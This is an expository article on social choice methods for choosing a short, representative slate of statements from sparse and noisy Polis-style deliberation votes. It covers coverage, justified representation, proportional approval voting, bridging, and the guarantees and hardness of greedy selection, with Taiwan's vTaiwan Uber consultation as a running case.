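# Choosing a representative set of statements from sparse and noisy votes

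## What is being chosen, and from what kind of votes?

In an online deliberation, a large group of people answers an open question by writing short statements and voting on each other's. This can easily produce hundreds of statements, sometimes thousands, which is far more than anyone will read, so a person or an algorithm has to pick a handful to stand for the rest. How to pick them so that they represent the participants is a question for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective result. Almost no participant votes on every statement, but textbook methods assume that every voter has recorded an opinion on every option.

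Most of the research is based on Polis, an open-source web application that dates from 2012. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. An organiser posts a prompt and can add a few opening statements. Each participant then sees one statement at a time and answers "agree", "disagree" or "pass". A participant who finds a view missing can write a new statement, which the platform shows to others for a vote. Nobody can reply to a statement, so each one has to make sense on its own. Audrey Tang, who became Taiwan's digital minister, explains in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* that the lack of replies also takes away much of the motive for trolling.

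Researchers return most often to Taiwan's 2015 discussion of Uber, which ran on a public consultation process called vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* reports that g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, built the process at the government's request after the mass protests of 2014. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*, several government services asked vTaiwan to take up the conflict between Uber and the taxi trade, and facilitators approached Uber drivers, taxi companies and policy makers. The prompt in vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* was whether UberX should have to obey the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. Participants had to begin each statement with "I feel", put separate feelings into separate statements and avoid questions. According to a note for participants, the purpose was to find the different groups and the opinions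 they shared, not to count heads.

### Why a short list

After four weeks, the Uber discussion had yielded a handful of points of consensus, which helped set the agenda of a live-streamed public meeting on 27 August 2015, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Such a list has to be short, because a meeting cannot work through two hundred points.

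The list also goes back to the participants themselves. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes large deliberations as a loop in which people contribute ideas, others react to them, the platform presents a condensed version of the discussion, and that version prompts new ideas. Each participant has seen only a small part of the discussion, so the condensed version is the only view they all share. Its length may depend only on how many statements fit comfortably on a screen. A lopsided selection misreports the discussion so far and also affects what people write next, since they are responding to it. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) adds that trust matters too, because people who can see that their input counted are more willing to take part again.

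The reader of the selected statements can also be software. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) examines the use of large language models on Polis conversations and warns that limits on how much text a model can process at once significantly affect the quality of the results. A developer who wants public input to shape an AI system has a similar problem, because someone has to condense the statements before they can serve as instructions for a model.

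### The vote table

The input is a table with one row for each of the n participants and one column for each of the m statements. The entry in row i and column j, written v(i, j), is 1 if participant i approved statement j, 0 if they voted but did not approve it, and unknown if they never voted on it. Grossi marks unknown entries with a star. Let S(i) be the set of statements that participant i really approves, including those they have never seen. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the differences between the recorded votes and these sets.

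A "pass" has no obvious value in a table where 1 means approval and 0 means disapproval. Lindeboom and colleagues need one or the other in every entry for their experiments, so they count a pass as a 0 and fill the unknown entries with 0s too. They chose this as the worst case, because any selection of statements then appears to satisfy as few participants as the recorded votes allow.

The table does not include the text of the statements. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the Uber discussion, found that Polis's algorithm sorted opinion into a camp for Uber and a camp against it, although the statements and their order suggested more nuanced positions and some room for dialogue. This criticism concerns how Polis groups people, but part of it applies to any method that uses only votes. Two statements with nearly the same meaning are treated as separate columns, and a participant who half agrees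 has to round their answer up or down.

Most of the table of votes from the Uber discussion is empty. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that the discussion collected 197 statements and that the average participant voted on 10.57 of them, about 5%. Lindeboom and colleagues give 1,921 participants for the published data, while Shareable reported 3,000. With 1,921 participants, a complete table would need about 378,000 votes, and the participants cast roughly 20,300.

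That comes to about 103 votes for the average statement, enough to estimate its popularity to within about ten percentage points if the votes came from a random sample. But if every participant had voted on ten or eleven statements drawn at random, only about five people in the whole discussion would have voted on both statements in any given pair. That is too few to show whether the two statements appeal to the same people or to different ones.

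Other deliberations have less sparse vote tables, though most entries are still blank. Lindeboom and colleagues examined 18 Polis data sets and found that the average participant had seen 18.2% of the statements. Of the answers, 56.3% were approvals, 27.3% disapprovals and 16.4% neutral. Multiplying these averages suggests that a typical table has roughly 102 approvals, 50 disapprovals, 30 neutral answers and 818 blanks per 1,000 entries. If every participant had voted on every statement, the share of approvals could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 92%.

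There are good reasons to doubt that the missing votes resemble the observed ones. Polis chooses which statements to show partly by how people have already voted, so the observed votes are not a random sample of all possible votes. The number of votes per person also varies widely. In many of the 18 data sets, up to a third of the participants voted on only one statement, often one they had written themselves, while a few people voted on hundreds. (Polis leaves anyone with fewer than seven votes out of its own map of opinions.) The heavy voters supply most of the information about pairs of statements, and they may think differently from people who leave after one vote.

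### Three problems that share the name "noise"

Writers on this subject use "noise" for at least three different things, which have different remedies.

Sampling error arises because each vote comes from one person while the slate is supposed to represent everybody. If half of a population approves a statement, a random sample of 100 people will usually put the figure between 40% and 60%, and a sample of 1,000 between 47% and 53%. Halpern and colleagues use "noisy query" in this sense. Their algorithm shows some statements to one randomly drawn participant, who answers truthfully, so the noise comes only from sampling. Asking more people reduces this error, provided that the people who answer are a random draw. In the Uber case, facilitators looked for participants among the interested parties, so formulas for random samples can't be used to generalize from them to Taiwan, and the slate at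 best represents those who took part.

Missing votes are the blanks in the table, and they would remain even if the entire population took part. Grossi gives three reasons: people come and go, so only some are available at any moment; new statements keep arriving, which earlier participants never saw; and eventually there are too many statements for one person to consider. Adding participants helps only if they vote on the right statements. A thousand more people who each vote on one statement would improve the estimates of every statement's popularity but give no information about which statements share supporters.

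A wrong vote contradicts what the participant thinks. Lindeboom and colleagues expect wrong votes from people who have to answer a great many questions. In their model, every recorded answer has the same probability p, below one half, of being the opposite of the participant's real view, and errors are independent. Their published experiments set p at 0.1, which is an assumption rather than a measured error rate for Polis users. At that rate, about 10% of the people who see a statement that nobody supports will still approve it, and adding voters brings the measured approval rate closer to 10% rather than to the true value of zero.

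Real deliberations have sampling error, missing votes, and wrong votes all at once, but most of the mathematical results address only one or two of these problems. Halpern and colleagues treat sampling error and missing votes together, while Lindeboom and colleagues analyze wrong votes on the assumption that every participant can vote on every statement.

The two papers also measure effort in different units. A query set is the group of statements shown to one participant at one time, and t is the number of statements in it. Halpern and colleagues count query sets, while Lindeboom and colleagues count single votes, so one person answering t = 20 statements counts as one unit under the first measure and 20 under the second. The roughly 20,300 votes of the Uber discussion would fill about 1,000 query sets of that size.

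### Electing statements

Halpern and colleagues observe that choosing statements from such votes is the same task as electing a committee. The statements are the candidates, the participants are the voters, and each voter may approve as many candidates as they like. The result is a slate W, a set of exactly k statements. Results from the large literature on fair committees therefore apply to lists of statements, at least when every vote is known. Trying every possible slate is rarely practical. For the 197 Uber statements, there are about 49 trillion slates of size k = 8, the size Lindeboom and colleagues use in their experiments.

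The simplest rule is approval voting, which selects the k statements with the most approvals. According to Halpern and colleagues, Polis essentially uses this rule for its main list, but it counts support among the participants who saw each statement and adds a separate procedure to bring out the views of smaller groups. Approval voting is easy to explain and check, and it needs only each statement's popularity, the one thing a sparse table shows fairly well.

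Its weakness is that it judges statements one by one. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, 51% of the participants approve one set of statements and the other 49% approve a different set. Every place on the list goes to a statement the 51% approve, whatever the list's length, provided they have written enough statements to fill it. Nearly half of the participants then find nothing they support in the summary of their own discussion.

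The same thing can happen without two hostile camps. Suppose there are 100 participants, four statements (A, B, C and D) and a slate of k = 2. For now, assume that every vote is known and correct.

| Participants | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Approvals** | **60** | **50** | **50** | **55** |

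Approval voting chooses A, with 60 approvals, and D, with 55. Everyone who approves D also approves A, so adding D to the slate represents no one new. Of the 100 participants, 55 approve both statements, 5 approve only A, and 40 approve neither. Choosing B and C, the two least popular statements, would instead give every participant exactly one statement they approve.

Approval voting chooses A and D because together they collect 115 approvals, while B and C collect only 100. This total is the number of statements in S(i) that are on the slate, summed over all participants, and approval voting always makes it as large as possible. If the slate were a list of services that a town was going to provide, and each resident gained equally from every service they approved, the higher total would be a good reason to choose A and D. It is a weaker reason when the slate is supposed to show what a group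 of people thinks, since a second statement from the same 55 people adds little information about the other 45. Whether it is enough for everyone to have one statement, or whether larger groups deserve several, is a separate dispute.

Real votes show the same pattern. Halpern and colleagues combined votes from two Reddit forums, one about politics in general and one for American conservatives, predicted the missing votes statistically, and used several methods to select ten comments each. Under approval voting, about 60% of voters approved seven or more of the ten, while about 25% approved at most one. A method that accounts for overlap between supporters reduced the share approving at most one to less than 10%, but the share approving seven or more also fell, to about 40%. The Reddit data are unusually well suited to showing this pattern because the researchers picked the two forums for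 their political distance. On most of their Polis data sets, approval voting did surprisingly well.

In the 100-participant example, the approval totals in the bottom row of the table don't show how many people A and D leave out together. With 60 approvals for A and 55 for D, the two groups of supporters could overlap by as few as 15 people, in which case A and D would leave nobody out. They could also overlap by all 55, as they do here, and leave out 40. This is a problem for a real platform because only votes from participants who voted on both A and D can distinguish the two cases, and a discussion as sparse as the one about Uber may have about five such participants.

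## What makes a set of statements representative?

In the 100-participant example, the pair A and D has the most approvals, while the pair B and C has the most participants who approve at least one of its statements. Which pair is more representative depends on the aim, and *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) lists three that researchers commonly study. Excellence means picking the statements with the most approvals, as approval voting does. Diversity means giving as many participants as possible at least one statement they approve. Proportionality means giving each group of like-minded participants a share of the slate in proportion to its size. Deliberation platforms often pursue a fourth aim, bridging, which favours statements that opposed groups both approve.

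All four have exact definitions in terms of S(i), the set of statements that participant i really approves. A platform with a mostly empty vote table has to choose a definition and can then only estimate whether its slate meets it.

### Coverage

The usual measure of diversity is coverage, the share of participants who approve at least one statement on the slate W:

coverage(W) = (number of participants i for whom S(i) ∩ W is not empty) / n

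Chamberlin and Courant proposed the idea in 1983 for elections in which voters rank the candidates, and researchers still call the approval version the Chamberlin-Courant score. A participant who approves two of the selected statements adds no more to the score than one who approves only one. In the example, A and D cover 60% of the participants, A and B cover 80%, and B and C cover everyone.

*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) gives a theoretical argument for this measure. Suppose that when participants fall into separate blocs that approve of no statements in common, a good slate is one that gives as many people as possible at least one statement they approve of. Anyone who accepts this, along with some technical conditions such as treating all participants and all statements alike, must rank slates by coverage in every other case too. Someone who thinks a bigger bloc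 should get more statements would reject the starting assumption, so the theorem gives them no reason to use coverage.

### Justified representation

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) starts from groups instead of individuals. If n participants share k places, there are n/k participants for each place, so a group of that size has some claim to one, provided its members agree on something. A group is ℓ-large if it has at least ℓ · n/k members, and ℓ-cohesive if there are at least ℓ statements that every member approves.

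Justified representation (JR) concerns the case ℓ = 1. A slate satisfies JR if every group that is 1-large and 1-cohesive has at least one member who approves a statement on the slate. Such a slate exists for any set of votes, and a computer can find one quickly.

With 100 participants and k = 2, a slate violates justified representation (JR) if at least 50 people approve the same statement but none of them approves any statement in the slate. Only 40 people approve neither A nor D, 20 of whom approve only B and 20 only C, so the slate of A and D satisfies JR.

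Extended justified representation (EJR) applies the same idea to larger groups. For every ℓ from 1 to k, each group that is both ℓ-large and ℓ-cohesive must have a member who approves at least ℓ statements on the slate. If 100 people choose ten statements and 30 of them agree on three, then at least one of the 30 must approve at least three statements on the slate. EJR does not rule out A and D either, because a group could claim both places only if it included all 100 participants and they agreed on two statements, and they don't agree on even one.

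### Proportional approval voting

Proportional approval voting (PAV) gives every slate a score and picks the highest. If participant i approves a(i) statements on the slate, the score is

PAV(W) = (1/n) · Σ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a(i)), summed over all participants i.

The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed the rule in 1895, as Aziz and colleagues note. The slate of A and D scores 87.5 points, or 0.875 per participant, because 55 participants contribute 1.5 points each, five contribute 1 each and 40 contribute none.

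| Slate | Total approvals | Coverage | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 115 | 60% | 0.875 |
| A, B | 110 | 80% | 0.95 |
| B, C | 100 | 100% | 1.00 |

Approval voting, coverage and PAV belong to the same family of scores, which differ in how much each of a person's approved statements counts. Approval voting counts every one as 1, while coverage counts the first as 1 and the rest as 0. PAV lies between them because giving someone a second approved statement adds to the score, but less than giving someone else their first.

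Aziz and colleagues proved that the fractions 1/2, 1/3 and so on are the only weights in this family that guarantee EJR. To see why they work, suppose that W has the highest PAV score, yet each member of some ℓ-large, ℓ-cohesive group approves at most ℓ − 1 statements in W. Then W lacks at least one statement that the whole group approves. Adding that statement is worth at least 1/ℓ to each member, and since the group has at least ℓ · n/k members, the total score rises by at least n/k.

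The slate now has k + 1 statements, so one must be removed. For a participant who approves j of them, removing any one of those j lowers the score by 1/j, and these possible losses add up to 1. Across all participants they add up to at most n, so at least one statement can be removed with a loss of at most n/(k + 1) points, which is less than the n/k points gained. This statement can't be the new one, because removing that would undo the whole gain. The swap therefore raises the score, which is impossible if W already had the highest. Setting ℓ = 1 gives the proof for JR.

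### Where coverage and proportionality part

Coverage and PAV both choose B and C in the 100-participant example, but they disagree in a simpler case. Suppose 90 of 100 participants approve P, Q and R, the other ten approve only S, and k = 3. A slate without S covers at most 90 people, while P, Q and S cover all 100, so maximizing coverage requires S. PAV instead chooses P, Q and R, which score 90 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 165 points, while P, Q and S score 90 × 1.5 + 10 = 145. PAV prefers R to S because a third statement for the large group adds 30 points and S adds only ten. With 100 participants in total, the small group would need more than 25 members to win a place under PAV.

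EJR permits both slates. The 90 are enough to claim two places but not three, which would take all 100 participants, and the ten are well short of the 33.3 needed for one. EJR does rule out a slate of P, S and a statement that nobody approves, even though that slate also covers everyone.

Lindeboom and colleagues argue for coverage partly on grounds of trust. They also think that including more people is worthwhile in itself, and that a diverse slate gives a broader picture of what the group thinks, which matters more as the number of statements grows. Finally, they draw on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that groups reason better when their members think differently. Since the chosen statements are usually the basis for further discussion, an unfamiliar view may contribute more than a third version of a common one. By this reasoning, S should be chosen so that the ten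 people who support it are represented, while R is mostly repetition.

The weakness of coverage is that it ignores a group's size once the group has one statement. Let k = 10, and suppose that the 90 and the ten have each written at least nine statements that all their own members approve. A slate with one statement from the 90 and nine from the ten gets the same coverage score as a slate with nine from the 90 and one from the ten, because both cover everybody. EJR, by contrast, requires nine statements for the 90 and one for the ten.

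Halpern and colleagues want proportionality because the slate can affect the health of the conversation and the decisions that follow. In their case of a 51% majority and a 49% minority, a list of ten could have nine statements from one side and one from the other and still have the best possible coverage. PAV would give each side five. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) similarly argues that if a slate includes a statement and its opposite, readers can easily think the two views are equally common, even when far more people hold one of them.

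A platform could correct that impression by printing the level of support next to each statement. This would remove much of the objection to coverage when the slate only describes opinions, because readers could see that S has ten supporters. It would help less when a place on the slate also gives a statement influence, for example when a meeting divides its time equally among the statements. Neither side has a mathematical argument that settles the dispute, because the theorems assume different purposes for a place on the slate.

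### How little JR requires

JR is weaker than its definition may suggest, because representing one member of a group is enough to satisfy it for the whole group. In *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) call it "a very weak axiom" and give a small example, enlarged here. Suppose k = 8 and 2,000 participants form eight camps of 250, each with a statement that all its members and nobody else approve. One more statement has eight supporters, one from each camp. A slate of that statement and seven that nobody approves satisfies JR, although 1,992 people approve nothing on it.

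One repair is to require that every member of each such group approve at least one chosen statement. Aziz and colleagues called this semi-strong JR. It rules out the slate of A and D in the 100-participant example, because 20 of the 50 supporters of B approve neither statement, and it accepts the slate of B and C. For some votes, however, no slate meets this requirement. Chingoma and colleagues show a case with 12 participants, three places and four statements, in which each statement has enough supporters to claim a place. *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) considers the stronger requirement that each member of a group approve as many chosen statements as the group's size would justify. That is not always possible either, and finding out whether it is can be computationally intractable.

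A different problem arises when a few statements are very popular. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) describes a slate of seven in which two popular statements satisfy JR on their own, so the other five can be anything. Coverage has the same problem. Suppose all 100 participants approve a bland statement X, 50 of them also approve Y, the other 50 also approve Z, and k = 5. A slate of X and four statements that nobody approves satisfies JR and covers everyone.

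To prevent this, *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed balanced justified representation (BJR). Each participant is assigned one statement on the slate, and each statement is assigned to n/k participants, rounded up or down. The slate satisfies BJR if some such assignment leaves no group of at least n/k people who all approve the same statement but don't approve the ones they were assigned. In the example, X can be assigned to only 20 people, so at least 30 supporters of Y are assigned statements they reject. The slate fails because 20 such people are enough to form a group.

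Fish and colleagues had in mind statements that each express a person's whole view of a topic. They argue that each person should have one statement that fits them closely, because a rule that adds up partial agreement across the slate favours vague, inoffensive statements. The general form of their definition, BJR, also accounts for degrees of agreement, such as when 50 people agree somewhat with X but strongly with Y. A table of ones and zeros does not record these degrees, so with only that data, a slate of five bland statements that everyone approves would satisfy BJR.

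BJR doesn't solve the original problem with A and D. Each statement can be paired with at most 50 participants, but all 60 people who approve A or D can still be paired with a statement they approve. The remaining 40 are too few to object.

In Fish and colleagues' original wording of BJR, somebody in the group must be paired with a statement that person approves. Hafid and colleagues write that the person must be paired with the same statement the group shares. In the 100-participant example, A, B, C and D each have at least 50 supporters, so on a literal reading of the stricter wording, all four would need a place on a slate of two. Under the original wording, the slate of B and C satisfies BJR. Hafid and colleagues also propose DiverseBJR, which is meant to exclude near-duplicates by comparing who approves each statement. They don't prove that a slate satisfying DiverseBJR exists whenever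 one satisfying BJR does.

Chingoma and colleagues go furthest in avoiding bland statements. Their distinctive representation requires JR and also requires every statement on the slate to have exactly n/k supporters, rounded up. B and C qualify with 50 each, but A, with 60, has too many. Votes rarely fit such a rule exactly, so they also define a local version, which only requires that no permitted swap bring a statement closer to the target. Penalizing a statement for having too many supporters makes sense if the slate should show how groups differ, but not if it should show common ground.

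### Bridging, and JR as a safeguard

Bridging starts from a division of the participants into groups, such as left, centre and right, or clusters that an algorithm finds in the votes. A common version scores each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least:

bridging(j) = the lowest share, over all groups g, of members of g who approve statement j

Other versions multiply the groups' approval rates. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes using the lowest-share version, under the name "max-min agreement", in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. This version is appealing in that setting because a slate of each side's favourite statements would only restate the conflict.

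If the two groups in the 100-participant example are the 50 supporters of B and the 50 supporters of C, then A scores 60%, because 30 people in each group approve it. D scores 54%, with 28 supporters in one group and 27 in the other. B and C score zero. Bridging therefore chooses A and D, as approval voting does, and has the same weakness of judging statements one at a time.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, worry that bridging may promote moderate comments at the expense of people with more ideological views. They still want to use bridging, because earlier research links approval across groups to less toxic and more informative comments. They propose that a platform keep the score it prefers, such as bridging, civility or popularity, and choose the slate with the highest total score among those that satisfy justified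 representation (JR). They point out that JR needs no information about anyone's politics or background, and that the groups it protects change with the topic because they come from the votes.

The constraint can lower the total score. Revel and colleagues measure this by the price of JR, which is the best total without the constraint divided by the best total with it. If scores depend only on a comment's text, this ratio may be unlimited, because the only comments a group agrees on may be ones the classifier rates at zero. For bridging, the ratio can be as high as k, so in the worst case the constraint reduces the best total for a slate of ten to a tenth.

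The loss in score is much smaller if participants fall into a few groups, say γ of them, and the members of each group all approve of at least one statement in common. Then γ statements are enough to give everyone a statement they approve of, and the other k − γ places can go to the highest-scoring statements. The best possible score is at most k/(k − γ) times the score of this slate. With eight places and two groups, that ratio is at most 8/6, so the slate keeps at least three quarters of the best possible score.

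Revel and colleagues tested the idea on comments about campus protests from two sessions of about 300 people each on Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis. For each of ten questions, they chose eight comments with and without requiring JR. They used three scores: the number of approvals, the lowest approval rate among left-, centre- and right-leaning participants, and ratings from Google text classifiers for qualities such as curiosity and respect.

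| Score used for the ranking | Participants with no approved comment, without JR | With JR | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Bridging | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifiers | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Without any constraint, the slates chosen using the text classifiers satisfied JR for all ten questions, while those chosen by bridging did so for five and those chosen by number of approvals for three. The researchers had not expected this, and offer one possible explanation: Remesh, which predicts the votes that participants never cast, may predict more approval for longer comments, which also score higher with the classifiers. The whole experiment depends on these predicted votes.

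In every question, at most two comments were enough to satisfy JR. At least six places therefore remained to be filled by the platform's own score, which explains why requiring JR lowered that score so little. This is also the gap that Hafid and colleagues criticize. The method probably contributed to the improvement in coverage too. Revel and colleagues filled the first places by repeatedly adding comments that reached new people, and stopped when the slate satisfied JR. A method that satisfied JR in some other way could have left many more people out. In the 100-participant example, requiring JR would change nothing, since A and D already satisfy it.

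### Statements as parts of arguments

In *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) raise an objection that applies to all these definitions. A comment is usually one argument in a larger discussion, and well-supported comments may contradict each other. The paper proposes choosing a few viewpoints, each a consistent set of statements.

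The method needs a record of which statements attack which others. A set of statements is admissible if none of them attack each other and if, whenever an outside statement attacks one of them, at least one of them attacks it back. A viewpoint is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. The method then selects a few viewpoints. To measure how well these represent a participant, it takes the viewpoint closest to that participant and calculates the share of the participant's approved statements that appear in it.

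Bernreiter and colleagues illustrate this with eight statements from a Polis discussion of electoral reform in Canada. Two favour the existing system, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins, three favour proportional representation, and three concern the merits of particular alternatives. The researchers added the attacks by hand, which gave eight possible viewpoints of three to five statements each. Someone who approved one statement for the existing system and two for proportional representation would find all three in one of these viewpoints, but only one or two in others.

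The most common ballot, cast by 33 people, approved only the statement that a party's share of seats should reflect its share of the vote. Another statement is needed to defend that one against an attack, so the ballot isn't an admissible set. Bernreiter and colleagues assume that most people haven't considered every comment, so they treat such a ballot as part of a viewpoint the voter would reach with more time, not as a mistake. This is a generous reading of sparse votes, but it attributes to people opinions they never expressed.

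It also gives a lot of power to whoever records the attacks. Seven participants approved all three statements for proportional representation and one that credits the existing system with more stable governance. The method counts their ballots as contradictory because the researchers marked a conflict between stable governance under the existing system and fewer wild policy swings under proportional representation. A participant could reasonably believe both, since a government can be secure in office and still reverse its predecessor's policies. Bernreiter and colleagues suggest that moderators, participants or text-mining software could supply the attacks. For the 197 statements in the Uber discussion, that would mean checking 19,306 pairs.

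## How good is greedy selection when every vote is known?

Suppose a platform has decided to maximize coverage and knows how every participant would vote on every statement. It still has to find the best slate. This is the maximum coverage problem in computer science: given m sets, choose the k that together contain the most elements. Here each set is one statement's supporters. With four statements and k = 2, there are only six pairs to compare, but the 197 Uber statements give 49 trillion slates of eight, too many to compare by hand.

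Greedy selection avoids this by building the slate one statement at a time. At each step it adds the statement with the largest marginal gain, which is the number of participants who approve that statement but none of those already on the slate. For the Uber discussion, a slate of eight takes about three million look-ups in the vote table (8 × 197 × 1,921), which is very little work for a computer.

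In the 100-participant example, greedy selection starts with A, which has 60 supporters. The gain from D then drops from 55 to zero, while B and C would each add 20 people. Greedy selection adds one of those two and reaches 80 participants. That is 20 more than approval voting reaches with A and D, but 20 fewer than B and C reach together. Greedy selection misses that better pair because it starts with A and never removes a statement it has chosen.

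### How far it can fall behind

There is a limit to the shortfall, and the proof is short. Let OPT be the number of participants that the best slate of size k covers, and G(i) the number that greedy selection covers after i steps. At that point, at least OPT − G(i) people approve something on the best slate but nothing that greedy selection has chosen. The k statements on the best slate reach all of these people between them, so at least one of the k must reach (OPT − G(i))/k of them or more. Greedy selection adds the statement with the largest gain, so its next step gains at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap:

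OPT − G(i + 1) ≤ (1 − 1/k) · (OPT − G(i))

The gap starts at OPT and shrinks by at least this factor k times, which gives

G(k) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · OPT

The factor in front of OPT is an approximation ratio, the share of the best possible score that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach. For k = 2, this ratio is 0.75. In the example, the gap fell from 100 to 40 and then to 20, while the proof allowed gaps of up to 50 and then 25.

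With other votes, the result of greedy selection is closer to the limit. Suppose 50 people approve Y, the other 50 approve Z, and X has 51 supporters, 26 from the first group and 25 from the second. Greedy selection picks X and then Z, which together cover 76 of the 100 people.

| Slate size k | Guarantee for greedy selection | Guarantee for approval voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.333 |
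| 5 | 0.672 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.656 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.100 |
| Very large | 0.632 | close to 0 |

As k grows, the greedy ratio falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, but never below it. (The ratio is larger for short slates, as Lindeboom and colleagues' figures for k = 3 and k = 10 show, although they remark that it can be smaller.) Approval voting guarantees only 1/k. Its most popular statement reaches at least that share of the people the best slate reaches, but the other k − 1 statements may have exactly the same supporters.

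Filmus and Ward (2012), in *The Power of Local Search*, trace the greedy guarantee to a 1977 paper on where to locate bank accounts. Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*, proved it for a version of maximum coverage in which each chosen set must also meet structural constraints. *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) deals with a much wider class of scores. A score is submodular if a statement's marginal gain never rises as the slate grows. Coverage has this property, and so does the PAV score, because a statement is worth less to people who already have others. The ratios in the table therefore hold for the PAV score too, if greedy selection uses PAV gains. They don't carry over to extended justified representation (EJR), because the proof that PAV satisfies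 EJR assumes a slate that no swap can improve.

Greedy selection by coverage satisfies justified representation (JR). Suppose it ended with a group of at least n/k people who all approve some statement c but nothing on the slate. Nobody in this group was ever covered, so adding c at any step would have covered at least n/k new people. Greedy selection always adds the statement that covers the most new people, so each of its k steps must also have covered at least n/k. Together the steps would have covered all n participants, so no such group could remain.

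The ratio of 0.656 describes the worst possible votes, but the argument behind the proof also gives a limit for the votes at hand. No slate of k statements can cover more people than the greedy slate does plus the sum of the k largest gains still available. If a greedy slate of eight covers 900 of 1,000 participants and the eight largest remaining gains add up to 40, then no slate of eight covers more than 940. A platform that wants to show people their input counted could publish this limit with the slate, with almost no extra computation.

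The list could also be longer. After 16 steps, greedy selection covers at least 88% as many people as the best eight statements do, because each step closes at least one eighth of the remaining gap in coverage.

### Why no fast method can promise more

*A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e by any fixed margin. A polynomial-time method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, would mean that computers can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time.

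The number 1 − 1/e comes from a construction in which a questionnaire has many questions, each with ten possible answers, and there is one participant for every possible combination of answers. Each statement is one answer to one question, so every statement has exactly 10% support. The ten answers to a single question together cover everyone, while one answer to each of ten different questions covers only 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%, which is also the greedy ratio for k = 10.

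In a single questionnaire, it is easy to see which ten statements belong together. Feige joins many such questionnaires so that each statement appears in several, and uses a logical formula to determine the connections. If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, the right slate covers every voter. If every setting leaves at least a certain fraction of the formula's clauses false, no slate covers much more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the voters. A fast method with a better guarantee could distinguish these two cases, which earlier work had shown to be as hard as any problem in NP.

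The theorem allows k to grow with the number of statements. If k stays at eight, a computer can in principle try every slate in polynomial time, although the polynomial is of degree eight. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, study a compromise: try every possible set of q opening statements, let greedy selection fill the other k − q places each time, and keep the best result. They guarantee a share of at least

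1 − ((k − q)/k) · ((k − q − 1)/(k − q))^(k − q)

With q = 0 this is plain greedy selection. For a slate of eight from 197 statements, the formula gives the following values.

| Opening statements tried (q) | Number of greedy runs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 197 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 19,306 | 0.749 |
| 3 | 1,254,890 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 60,862,165 | 0.842 |

In the 100-participant example, q = 1 is enough to find the best slate, because one of the four runs starts with B and then adds C.

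This becomes slow for longer slates. Manurangsi (2019), in *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage*, showed that any method that beats 1 − 1/e by a fixed margin needs a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to k, even if some slate of size k covers everybody. The result depends on Gap-ETH, the unproven assumption that it takes exponential time to tell formulas that can be made entirely true from those that fail on a fixed share of their clauses. *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* (2024) proves a nearly matching lower bound on running time under a weaker assumption, but only for some unspecified constant ratio.

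Lindeboom and colleagues take Manurangsi's theorem to mean that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e essentially requires checking every slate of size k. This fairly describes how the running time grows with k, but it is a little too pessimistic for a platform that wants eight statements. About 1.25 million greedy runs, a tiny fraction of the 49 trillion possible slates, raise the guarantee from 0.656 to 0.795.

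### Votes that are easier than the worst case

Hardness results of this kind show that no fast method succeeds on every vote table, but the votes of real people may be easier to handle. Lindeboom and colleagues credit Dominik Peters with a proof that the best slate is quick to find when the statements fit on a line, for example from left to right, so that every participant approves an unbroken stretch of it. Later researchers extended this to statements arranged in a circle and to votes that almost fit a line.

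If a method chooses statements from left to right in this order, anyone who approves both the new statement and an earlier choice must also approve everything in between, including the most recent choice. The gain from a new statement therefore depends only on the statement chosen just before it. For each statement and slate length, a computer can record the best coverage of any slate of that length ending with that statement, then use those records to compute the best coverage for the next length. With 197 statements and k = 8, this takes about 135,000 comparisons.

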